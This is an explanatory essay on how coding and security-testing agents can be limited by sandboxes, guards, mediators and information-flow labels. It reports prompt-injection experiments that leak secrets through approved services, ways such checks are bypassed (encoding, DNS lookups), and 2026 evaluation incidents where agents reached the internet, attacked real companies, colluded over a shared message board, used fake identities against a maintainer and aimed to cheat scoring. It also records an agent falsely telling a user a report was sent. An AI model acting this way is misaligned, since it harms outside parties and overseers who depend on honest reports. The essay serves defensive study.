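Jarmak makes a related argument for tasks that pass from one agent to another. Suppose a coordinator gives agent A's task to agent B, but A never receives the message and keeps working. Because A doesn't know it has been replaced, only a check at the protected system reliably stops its outdated change. Each assignment has a number, and the system accepts only changes that carry the current one. Those changes must still pass the normal checks.

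The server check is reliable only if the agent has no credentials that let it change the protection settings. The file that defines which tests to run is often in the same repository, so the project also has to prevent the agent from replacing it with an empty test run. The value of a passing result still depends on the quality of the tests. Jarmak notes that large organisations may not be able to run all their tests on every change because some test suites are too slow.

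The rule has also changed slightly. The agent can now make untested commits on its own machine, and the server refuses them only when they are about to enter the main branch. That is probably acceptable for most projects, since nobody else depends on the local commits. ActPlane can still save time, because an agent that learns about a missing test run when it tries to commit can fix the problem before building on it.

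## Sending a report without sending a secret

The rule "send no secret with the report" is harder to check than a rule about the order of events. In the bug-fix example, the agent is allowed to read the password file and to send a report to the approved service, so whether it follows the rule depends on what the report contains.

Singh and Srinivasa built their experiments around this conflict. In one task, the user asks the agent to add a short status note and follow the project's contributing guide. An attacker has written in the guide that every note needs an "environment fingerprint" taken from the configuration file and sent to the reporting service. The instruction looks like ordinary office procedure, and the agent is allowed to use that service.

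### A guard, a sandbox and a mediator

The experiments placed controls at three points. A guard checks each tool call before the harness carries it out. The guard receives the name of the service and the text of the message, but in the main experiments its rule used only the name. The sandbox is a container with no network connection, and certain protected files in it are read-only. The mediator runs outside the container and sends the requests that the guard has approved.

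Singh and Srinivasa ran each task twice under five combinations of these controls. The smaller test had seven tasks with an attack and four without (110 runs), and the larger one had 18 with an attack and 12 without (300 runs). Each run put a new random token in the configuration file. A run counted as harmful if the token reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the server it wasn't allowed to use, or if a protected file changed. The researchers checked for harm using the messages the servers received and the saved files, because a control's log can record a block even when the data got out by another route.

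| Controls | Harmful attack runs, smaller test | Harmless runs completed, smaller test | Harmful attack runs, larger test | Harmless runs completed, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
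| The same, with text matching | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

With the sandbox alone, no attack caused observed harm, but the agent couldn't upload anything. In the larger test, the agent completed all 12 harmless runs that stayed on the machine and failed all 12 that needed an upload. Both failures in the smaller test were runs of the same upload task.

The mediator restored every upload, but it also delivered secrets because the guard had approved the destination, the sandbox's network ban didn't apply to the mediator, and nothing checked the message. In the larger test, adding the sandbox and the mediator to the guard helped a little. With the guard alone, six runs were harmful. Two changed protected files, and four were disclosures through the approved service. The sandbox prevented the file changes by making those files read-only, but there were still four disclosures.

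These numbers come from a few tasks that the researchers wrote and had already explored. The agent was one model with 8 billion parameters running on a local machine, and no attacker adjusted the injected text after seeing a defence work. Half or more of the attack runs did no harm even without controls, so the sandbox's "0 of 14" should be compared with 7 harmful runs, not 14. In the sandboxed runs, the harness also refused some calls before they reached the container. The experiments are good evidence that the failure can happen, but they don't show how often it would happen elsewhere.

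### Permission to use a destination

Singh and Srinivasa summarise the problem as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". Allowlisting the reporting service controls where a message may go but not what it may contain, and in this task the useful message and the harmful one go to the same address.

The guard and the sandbox missed the secret for different reasons. The guard had access to the whole message, so a better rule might have caught the disclosure. The sandbox had access only to the destination, so its rule couldn't have blocked the secret without also blocking the report.

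Sometimes an action is permitted that nobody has recognised as a way to send data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which a code file contained a hidden instruction to read secret keys and pass them to a network diagnostic command. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran this one without asking. The command first looked up the address of the host it was given, and the lookup carried the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

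The mistake was assuming that looking up a name discloses nothing. In a sandbox with no network connection, the lookup would have failed. A proxy outside the sandbox can avoid the problem by checking the name against its allowlist before looking it up, as OpenShell's supervisor does.

### Searching the message for the secret

The last row of the table adds a simple check on content. At the start of a run, the harness stores every non-comment line of at least eight characters from the configuration file. It then refuses any upload that contains one of those lines.

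In the smaller test, this stopped both disclosures and blocked no legitimate upload. In the larger test, it missed two disclosures, both on the same task. The line in the file consisted of a name, an equals sign and the secret value. The agent sent only the value, in a field called `fingerprint`, so no complete line matched. The injected text had asked for a fingerprint, and the value alone was a natural way to supply one. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to avoid the check.

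A shorter pattern would have caught those two messages, but a secret can take many forms. In a separate study of 72 runs, the injected text asked for the file in base64, a standard way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The line check missed the secret both times. The researchers' own detector, which they had prepared to recognise base64, missed three of the eight encoded disclosures. The researchers found those three only by decoding the messages afterwards. The detector searched for the encoded form of the whole file or of the token alone, but base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so the same token can look different when other text comes before it.

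Checks that search for secrets share this weakness. An attacker can get past them by putting the secret in any form they don't recognise.

### The OpenShell follow-up

The guard in these tests was a small set of rules written for the study, so Singh and Srinivasa repeated the comparison with two existing tools. SafeAgents inspects a model's tool calls with a built-in scanner and passes some suspicious calls to a language model judge, which in this study was the same local model that ran the agent. OpenShell supplied the sandbox. The researchers' mediator did no further checks and forwarded any upload that SafeAgents allowed.

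| Controls | Harmful attack runs, of those with a valid result | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, no mediator | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 7 | 4 of 4 |

As before, OpenShell stopped both the attacks and the legitimate uploads, and the mediator let both through. In the two harmful runs with all the controls in place, the service received the complete configuration file in encoded form. The scanner found nothing suspicious in those calls, so the judge never received them.

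Only 68 of the 80 runs produced a valid result. In the other 12, the judge reached its limit of 256 output tokens before finishing its answer, and SafeAgents blocked the call as a precaution. The researchers left these runs unscored. If all the unscored runs had been harmful, the last row would be 7 of 12. The researchers later replayed the 18 calls that had reached the judge, this time with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and it blocked every one. But a better judge wouldn't have prevented the two disclosures, because the judge only receives what the scanner flags.

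### Listing the messages that may go out

A mediator can avoid searching messages for secrets by permitting only those on a list. Singh and Srinivasa call this list a publication contract. Theirs permitted four strings. Each was the text `status=ok`, alone or followed by an encoded copy of one fixed public file, with or without a line break at the end.

In a 12-run test, the exact contract blocked both attacks but also both legitimate uploads. The project's instructions showed the line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, as programmers often write it. The agent copied those two characters, but the contract required an actual line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent told the user that it had published the report, although the service had received nothing.

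A second version of the contract treated several ways of writing a line break as equivalent, and decoded the attached file before comparing it with the public one. In four further runs, it blocked both attacks, and both legitimate reports went through. The researchers wrote this version after seeing what had gone wrong with the first, and four runs on one pair of tasks are very little evidence. In an earlier attempt at the same test, one legitimate run reached its step limit before trying to publish anything.

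Unlike the line check, however, the contract doesn't depend on identifying the secret or predicting how someone might disguise it, because only messages on the list can leave the machine. This syntactic check enforces a rule about meaning because a person has decided in advance that the permitted messages are harmless.

The drawback is that the agent can't write anything new. A developer might want the report to explain how the bug arose, and nobody can list such explanations beforehand. A form with fixed fields would let the agent report more, such as a status, the name of a changed file and the number of warnings. But even a number can reveal information about a secret, for example if the warning count matches the length of a password.

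### Following a label from the file to the network

Another approach records where a message's contents came from and ignores the message's form. The 72-run study included a crude version, in which the harness refused every upload and shell command after the agent had used its file-reading tool on the configuration file. This is close to Schneider's rule against sending after reading. It prevented all the disclosures in the study, but it also refused all five attempts to send a legitimate report and five shell commands on the same task, at least four of which would only have encoded a public file.

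Labels make this kind of rule more selective. Suppose an administrator gives the configuration file the label `SECRET` and forbids any process with that label to open a network connection. In ActPlane, the label would spread as follows:

1. The agent runs a program that reads the configuration file. The kernel adds `SECRET` to the program's process.
2. The program encodes what it has read and writes the result to `notes.txt`. The kernel adds `SECRET` to that file.
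3. A second program, which has never opened the configuration file, reads `notes.txt`. Its process receives the label too.
4. The second program tries to connect to a server. The kernel finds the label and blocks the connection.

The encoding that defeated the line check does not affect the label, because the label depends on which process read which file. According to Zheng and colleagues, a label on an object means that information from the labelled source may have reached that object.

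The "may" matters because the kernel labels whole processes. When a program reads a file, the kernel copies the bytes into the program's memory. The program can then combine, encode or ignore them without making a system call. When it writes something, the kernel has the output but no record of how the program computed it. The message "status=ok" might have nothing to do with the password, or the program might send it only if the password begins with a certain letter. To avoid missing a leak, the kernel has to treat everything the process sends after the read as potentially secret.

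Some research systems follow individual bytes or processor instructions instead. Zheng and colleagues chose whole objects, despite the loss of precision, because tracking them throughout a session adds little overhead.

### When everything carries the label

This loss of precision is severe for a coding agent. Suppose the agent prints the configuration file to find out why the software won't start. The printing program gets the label and passes its output to the harness. If the monitor treats the pipe between them like a file, the harness gets the label too. The harness then has to send the output to the remote model, but the rule would block that connection. The administrator could add an exception for the model's server, but the harness would still carry the label and pass it on to every program it starts.

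From then on, the agent couldn't download a package or send even a harmless report. The repaired `login.py` would also carry the label, because a labelled process wrote it, and so would any Git process that read it. An agent could lose network access for the rest of the session by reading one line of one file. This problem is called over-tainting.

ActPlane never removes a label during normal tracking. For over-tainting, Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. That is hard to reconcile with their design, in which starting a process passes labels on to the child. If a child did begin without its parent's labels, a labelled agent could pass the secret to a new child and have the child send it, and the kernel would allow the connection because it would find no label.

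On one reading, the remedy is safe but much less useful. ActPlane lets whoever wrote a rule clear that rule's labels among their own processes, but nobody can clear safety labels inherited from a higher authority. A fresh subprocess might therefore lose only the labels from the agent's own rules and keep the administrator's `SECRET` label, so the report would still be blocked. The experiments didn't test this, because none of the 607 translated policies removed a label. Zheng and colleagues explain that over-tainting arises in long sessions, which their policy set didn't include.

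A fresh process is safe if it doesn't descend from a labelled one and receives only checked data from it. A trusted launcher that has never read the configuration file could start a small reporting program and give it only a message that matches a publication contract. The report would then leave without the label because a trusted component had approved its contents, which is called declassification. The kernel can block every other way out, but something outside the kernel has to decide whether the message is safe to send.

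### FIDES and CaMeL

The harness handles each message, tool argument and tool result separately, so it can label each one rather than a whole process. FIDES, the Microsoft system included in ActPlane's comparison, works this way.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Data made from several pieces takes on the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before a tool sends anything, FIDES can check that every recipient is allowed to read it. It can also require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to use the tool.

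A language model causes the same problem as a process does in the kernel. Its answer may depend on anything in its prompt, so FIDES gives the answer the combined labels of the whole prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls separating the sources inside a model an unsolved research problem. FIDES avoids much of this problem by keeping sensitive results out of the prompt. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES can store the data in a variable and give the planning model only the variable's name.

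Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The planning model calls the email tool, receives a variable holding the emails, and passes it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model writes the summary into another variable, which the planning model sends to the colleague. An attacker's email can spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add a tool call, because the planning model never reads the email.

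In the bug-fix example, the configuration file's contents could stay in such a variable. The agent could still write "fixed the login bug, all tests pass", and the mediator could send it, because the secret never entered the conversation. If the agent put the variable in the report, FIDES would block the message, since the reporting service isn't among the password's permitted readers. If the agent opened the variable to read the settings, its whole conversation would take on the stricter label, just as the harness does in the kernel's version.

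Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't stop one kind of leak. FIDES tracks where data goes, but not what the agent's choices reveal. If the agent sends a report only when the password is short, sending it reveals that the password is short. Full non-interference would prevent this, but only by forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which is over-tainting again.

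CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the two models more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy at each tool call. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but can't change the program.

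CaMeL's strictness is a drawback for coding. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that its plan can't depend on what the tools return, while FIDES lets the agent open a variable and accept the restrictions that follow. Someone fixing a bug rarely knows which file to change until they have read the code and seen a test fail. CaMeL seems better suited to tasks such as "send this month's invoice to the accountant", in which the user's request already determines the steps.

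### What precise labels gain

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, whose tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. With GPT-4o as the planning model, an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's instructions in 152 cases. With FIDES enforcing its rules, the benchmark counted three successful attacks, but the researchers excluded all three as harmless or wrongly scored, leaving none.

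They also tested an agent with a single label for its whole conversation, the closest equivalent to labelling a whole process. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | No label checks | One label for the conversation | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
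| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Finer labels recovered a good part of the lost work in three of the four areas. The exception was travel, where tools could often run even after the agent had read untrusted text. Hiding that text in variables therefore brought no benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. In these tests, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not confidential data, so the figures are indirect evidence of how well it would handle a password.

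Kolluri and colleagues later built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives its planning model the labels and the rules, so the model can choose steps that don't break them. Without any human approval, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It also reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label tracking. Those comparisons counted a task as failed whenever a rule blocked a step, although a real product would ask the user, and their baseline was agents that needed no permission for anything.

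Prudentia can ask the user to approve a piece of untrusted data once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email containing ten errands needs one approval instead of ten. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out this shortcut for secrets. They write that whether someone may disclose private information depends on the situation, so the user should approve each disclosure separately. In the bug-fix example, the developer would have to read any report that might contain the password.

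The results for CaMeL are mixed. Singh and Srinivasa quote its original figures, in which an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this loss of usefulness comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated attack cases and found a much larger loss. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, another of the defences, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks.

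All the percentages in that test are multiples of 2.5, so it may have had as few as 40 cases. With 40 cases, 2.5% would be a single attack. The difference in usefulness is too large to explain easily by chance, but it may reflect the choice of cases as much as CaMeL itself, since CaMeL is designed to restrict tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads.

### When the agent starts a shell

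FIDES and CaMeL both assume that information moves through tool calls. This assumption holds for an email tool, whose designer knows what it reads and returns, but not for a shell, where one call can run a script that reads any file, writes others and opens its own connections. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither system can observe what happens inside such a subprocess, which is why FIDES missed nearly all the hidden violations in their comparison.

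FIDES labels a tool's result by combining the labels of everything the tool might have read, so somebody has to supply that list. For a shell command, a safe list would include every file the command could open. The result of each command would then count as secret, and the agent would be over-tainted again. If the list left out the configuration file, a script could read that file and return the password as if it were public.

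A sandbox can supply part of the missing information. If the sandbox has no network connection, a script can't send anything directly, so every message has to go through the mediator, where the harness can check its label. If the sandbox also hides the configuration file from a command, the command can't have read the file itself, so the harness can leave the password out of the label on the result, provided that nothing else the command could read contains a copy. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

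It would work well for searching or formatting code, which doesn't require the password. Running the tests is harder because the software won't start without its configuration file. The test output would have to keep the label, and a report that quotes the output would need either a person to read it or a script to reduce the output to "passed" or "failed".

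## Acting only on authorised systems

The fourth rule in the bug-fix example is "act only on systems the user has authorised". A sandbox can limit which addresses an agent reaches, but an address doesn't show whether its owner has agreed to anything. In 2026, three organisations that test AI models for hacking ability found that agents in their tests had acted against real companies and people. In each case, the testers intended a stricter rule than the infrastructure enforced.

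In these tests, an agent tries to break into a practice target, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To measure what the model can do, the testers switch off some of the safeguards that would normally stop it from attacking. The surrounding infrastructure then has to keep the attacks from reaching other systems.

OpenAI published a technical report on its incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reviews the same incident for METR, which evaluates AI models. The other two accounts are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026).

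| Tester | Rule the testers intended | Rule the infrastructure enforced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack only the assigned target, with no internet access and no contact with other agents | No direct internet connection, but access to a shared service for software packages |
| Anthropic | Attack only machines inside a closed simulation | No effective limit, because the machines had live internet access |
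| AISI | Solve the practice challenge, using the internet to download tools | Separation from AISI's other systems, with open internet access |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks. Each task is to attack a program through one specified vulnerability, and Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions made this restriction clear. The agents worked in isolated containers and installed software through an internal package service. In July, this isolation failed and agents reached the public internet.

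Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, which process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

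OpenAI had also intended the agents to work alone, but the agents could leave text on the package service for others to read. They could do this with the access they already had for installing packages, without exploiting a vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway, mainly because they expected it to help the group cheat on the evaluation. Many had tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

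OpenAI describes the agents as seeking solutions from Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The latter conclusion is somewhat uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The difference would not have mattered to a network monitor, since the agents could have sent the same requests for either purpose.

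### A simulation connected to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment. Claude could therefore reach the organisations without breaking out of the environment.

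In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

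Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, notes that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, from a January session that its first review had left out. Raftari also describes a similar case in which Google's Gemini model accessed three real organisations during tests by Irregular in May. Google has published no technical report on the case, so the known details come from statements to journalists.

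### AISI's 122 runs

In 122 runs, AISI tested seven models on two practice networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it didn't specifically tell them not to misuse that access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

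Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, so they are weak evidence of how often models behave this way. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. The sandbox was meant to protect AISI's other systems, which no agent tried to attack. AISI had expected the agents to leave outsiders alone, but nothing in the infrastructure enforced this.

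### The same request to two servers

Suppose a practice server and a real company's server run the same login page with the same flaw. An agent can attack both by sending identical bytes, but only the attack on the practice server is authorised. A kernel or network monitor can distinguish the two requests by their destination addresses, but someone has to specify which address the agent may attack.

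A permitted request and a forbidden one can even go to the same address. If a company agrees to a security test that ends on Friday, a request permitted on Friday afternoon is forbidden on Saturday morning. The permission is in a contract or an email, and nothing on the network changes when it expires. This is the earlier problem of two runs with the same events, and here the sandbox lacks information about the owner's consent.

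Raftari points out that being able to reach a system over a network isn't the same as being authorised to use it. A route between two machines exists because someone connected their networks, often for an unrelated reason. In Anthropic's tests, the route existed by mistake.

Checking a company's name isn't a reliable substitute for consent either. If a proxy had allowed connections to the fictional company by name, and had looked that name up on the public internet, it could have applied its rule correctly and still connected Claude to the real company with the same name.

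A server requires a password or access token before granting access, but it checks only that the credential is valid, not that the user has permission to use it. For example, OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The credentials' owners had exposed them by accident and hadn't agreed to let anyone else use them.

### Separate networks, identities and credentials

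Testers can avoid much of this problem by putting the agent and its practice targets on a separate network with no route to anywhere else. "Connect only within this network" is a syntactic check, and a person has already decided which systems the agent may attack by choosing which machines to put there. On this network, a fictional company's name can't lead the agent to a real company's systems.

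This works only if the network is closed. Anthropic writes that it could have found its mistake by carefully validating every internet path before the tests. For example, a script inside the sandbox could try to contact an outside server and cancel the test if it succeeded. Raftari argues that testers should keep checking while the agent runs. OpenAI likewise warns that security gaps often appear later, when someone changes a system without realising the change affects security.

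If agents have to share a service but each run has its own account, the service can hide one run's files from the others and record which run wrote what. The service itself has to enforce this separation, though. OpenAI stopped giving new runs a shared credential in early July, but within days agents had built another message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that the package service doesn't isolate its users' activity from one another.

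Credentials can enforce a similar limit in ordinary software work. Suppose the developer in the bug-fix example has a test database and a production database with the same structure, and asks the agent to clear the login table in the test copy. The command would be identical for either database. If the agent has a password only for the test database, the production database can reject the agent's access without any information about the task.

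That protection fails if the agent finds or guesses another password. In the Google case, Gemini guessed one password and found the other credentials in public code repositories. A mediator could refuse every login that uses a credential it didn't supply, but it would have to control every route out of the sandbox and read the traffic to recognise those logins.

### What a permitted service can do

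An agent connected to a permitted service can do whatever it can get that service to do, whether or not the service's designers intended it. This includes using any of the service's own network connections, storage and privileges that it makes available.

Like the mediator in the bug-fix example, a package service makes its own connections from outside the sandbox, where the ban on internet access doesn't apply. If the agent can get the service to fetch something other than a package, the agent gains indirect internet access without making a forbidden connection.

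Some effects also spread beyond the service. Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems that Claude never connected to downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The harm depended on what other machines did with the agent's output, as it does with files that outside software reads and runs.

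A sandbox designer therefore has to examine the permitted services as well as the connections to them. For package downloads, a safer service might hold a fixed set of packages, with no internet connection and no way for agents to write to it. Agents could then read the packages but couldn't use the service to exchange messages or fetch anything else. However, someone would have to add any missing package by hand.

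OpenAI first cut off all outbound access from its research containers and later removed the package service. Its new rules bar high-risk tests from accessing the internet, even through another service, except for a restricted cache of web content that some tasks need. OpenAI is also adding a second, independent layer of network limits outside the sandbox.

### When the task needs the live internet

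AISI kept its agents connected to the internet because it wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It now plans finer network controls for these tests, like those it already uses in other evaluations. If the agents only need to download tools, a proxy could allow downloads from a short list of sites and block uploads. That would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions, because they largely involved posting code or sending messages and files.

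Other tasks require an agent to publish things. A coding agent that helps maintain an open-source project has to propose changes and answer reviewers' questions. The service that hosts the project receives the same type of request whether the proposed code fixes a bug or installs malware. A reply to a reviewer may be honest, or it may come from one of several fake identities that the agent controls.

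A proxy can restrict the agent to one account and one project, which would make it harder for the agent to invent supporters. It can also hold every message until a person approves it. But someone still has to judge whether the code is harmful and whether the message misleads its reader. In AISI's case, the maintainer made that judgement without help from the sandbox.

### Three kinds of failure

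Only OpenAI's agents defeated a control meant to stop them, although the incidents are often grouped together as sandbox escapes. Separating the failures makes it easier to see what a better sandbox could have changed.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the boundary: the infrastructure should have refused an action but didn't | OpenAI's agents reached the internet | Repair the flaw and add independent layers |
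| A rule too broad for its purpose: the infrastructure allowed more than the task needed | Anthropic's closed simulation had live internet access | Narrow the rule and test it before each run |
| A rule that can't be stated in the monitor's terms: permitted and forbidden actions look the same to it | An agent may discuss code with a maintainer but not deceive them | Give the decision to someone who can judge the content |

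To tell these failures apart, investigators can first check whether the infrastructure worked as configured. If it did, they can then ask whether the agent could have done its job with a narrower configuration. AISI's open internet access was broader than downloading tools required. But if an agent has to correspond with strangers, no list of permitted addresses would rule out deception.

One incident can involve several failures. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw to reach the internet, but their message board depended on an overly broad permission, so fixing the flaw alone would not have stopped them from exchanging messages. Measurements of how often models escape sandboxes cover flaws in the boundary and tell us little about the other two failures.

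### Whether better sandboxes would have been enough

The incidents led to a dispute about how much of the problem sandboxes can solve. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raised the question of whether test environments can keep pace with models that find security weaknesses themselves. By the end of September, there were enough competing arguments that Green, a cryptographer, wrote the blog post *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) to judge between them.

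People who favour better sandboxes can point to fairly ordinary mistakes. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. A closed network would have prevented all of them, whatever Claude concluded about its surroundings. OpenAI had warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and after an alert on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

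The models' behaviour also suggests that relying on their judgement is risky. In all four runs that reached the company with the duplicate name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but that never made it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. A newer research model stopped when it recognised that a target was real, but it had already broken in. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

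OpenAI treats its incident as a failure of alignment as well as security. Its agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities, so the sandbox's builders couldn't have fixed them in advance. OpenAI advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Anthropic's position also seems to have shifted. Raftari reports that by the end of August, Anthropic had identified two alignment problems in its incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

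OpenAI has some evidence that changes above the sandbox can help. In preliminary experiments after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task when OpenAI gave them the harness and instructions that its customers use. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These are the company's own results, and it chose the tests after learning what had gone wrong.

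Relying on the sandbox makes most sense for closed exercises, where the task needs no outside connection and a separate network can exclude real targets. It makes less sense for agents that work with live services and strangers, because the sandbox has to allow the same kinds of action that could do harm. Better-behaved models would help in both settings, but even a low rate of misconduct may be too high when many agents are running. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and the main message board began with a single agent's request for help.

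## Supplying the kernel with the purpose of an action

A monitor can't enforce a rule about purpose if permitted and forbidden runs produce the same events, so some designers try to give it more information. The information may come from the user, the agent, another model or the tool's own code. If it is wrong, the kernel will enforce the wrong limits as reliably as it would the right ones. The protection therefore depends on who vouches for the information as well as on how well the system enforces the resulting limits.

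### Rules written outside the agent

*ClawLess* assumes that an AI agent will eventually be lured into acting maliciously, so its policies come from outside the agent. The policies describe a computer as a set of files, processes, connections and devices, and specify what each of three scopes may do with them. The scopes are the monitor, the agent, and an inner sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads. One permission, called "Visible", lets the agent refer to a password file without reading it, so the agent can use a password that never enters its prompt.

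The policies pass through four steps:

1. A developer writes them as logical formulas, which can refer to earlier events. For example, once the agent has read a sensitive file, it may never again write to an outbound connection.
2. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold together, compares the system's configuration with the policies. If the developer has let the agent run downloaded scripts outside the inner sandbox, the solver reports a conflict.
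3. A compiler turns the permissions into conditions on system calls. `sendfile`, which copies data from a file to another file or a connection, requires permission to read the source and to write to the destination.
4. The agent runs on a user-space kernel such as gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's system calls in place of the real kernel. eBPF programs check each call.

In the ClawLess paper's example, the check runs at a tracepoint, which can't make a system call fail, and the paper doesn't explain how ClawLess then stops the call. The paper also contains no evaluation, so it doesn't show how much ClawLess slows an agent or how often it interrupts legitimate work.

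ClawLess describes its policies as "formally verified", but the solver proves only that the configuration agrees with the policies. It can't check whether the developer marked the right files as sensitive. Because the policies are fixed before the agent reads anything, a prompt injection can't change them. But they contain nothing about the user's current request, so they can't distinguish an upload the user wanted from an unwanted one unless the two differ in a way the developer anticipated.

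### Finding out what a tool can do

Some of the missing knowledge is about the tool rather than the user. A model chooses tools by their descriptions, which can be wrong. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. It does so, but it also sends the length of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. A company with confidential code might not want its tools to send anything.

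Their system, built at Brown University, takes its information from the tool's source code:

1. A static analysis, which examines code without running it, lists every kind of effect the tool could have. For the file-writing tool, the list includes a network write that depends on the text.
2. The analysis can't predict which file the tool will write to, because the path arrives only with the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each write in a small sandbox that compares the actual path with the limits for that call.
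3. A second analysis verifies that the developer has wrapped every effect and that no code can alter the limits on the way.
4. On the user's side, a policy engine compares the list of effects with the current policy. It either refuses the call or sends it to the tool along with the limits.

The policy can depend on the task. One example policy allows writes in the workspace if the user intends to edit files, and forbids network writes if the session contains sensitive data. Adam and colleagues assume that a trusted "oracle" supplies a correct policy, rather than trying to work out the intent themselves. In a finished product, the oracle might be a person or another language model.

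They tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one, by replaying recorded sessions:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed, of 3 | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 | 1 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Static analysis and a sandbox for each call | 3 | 3 |

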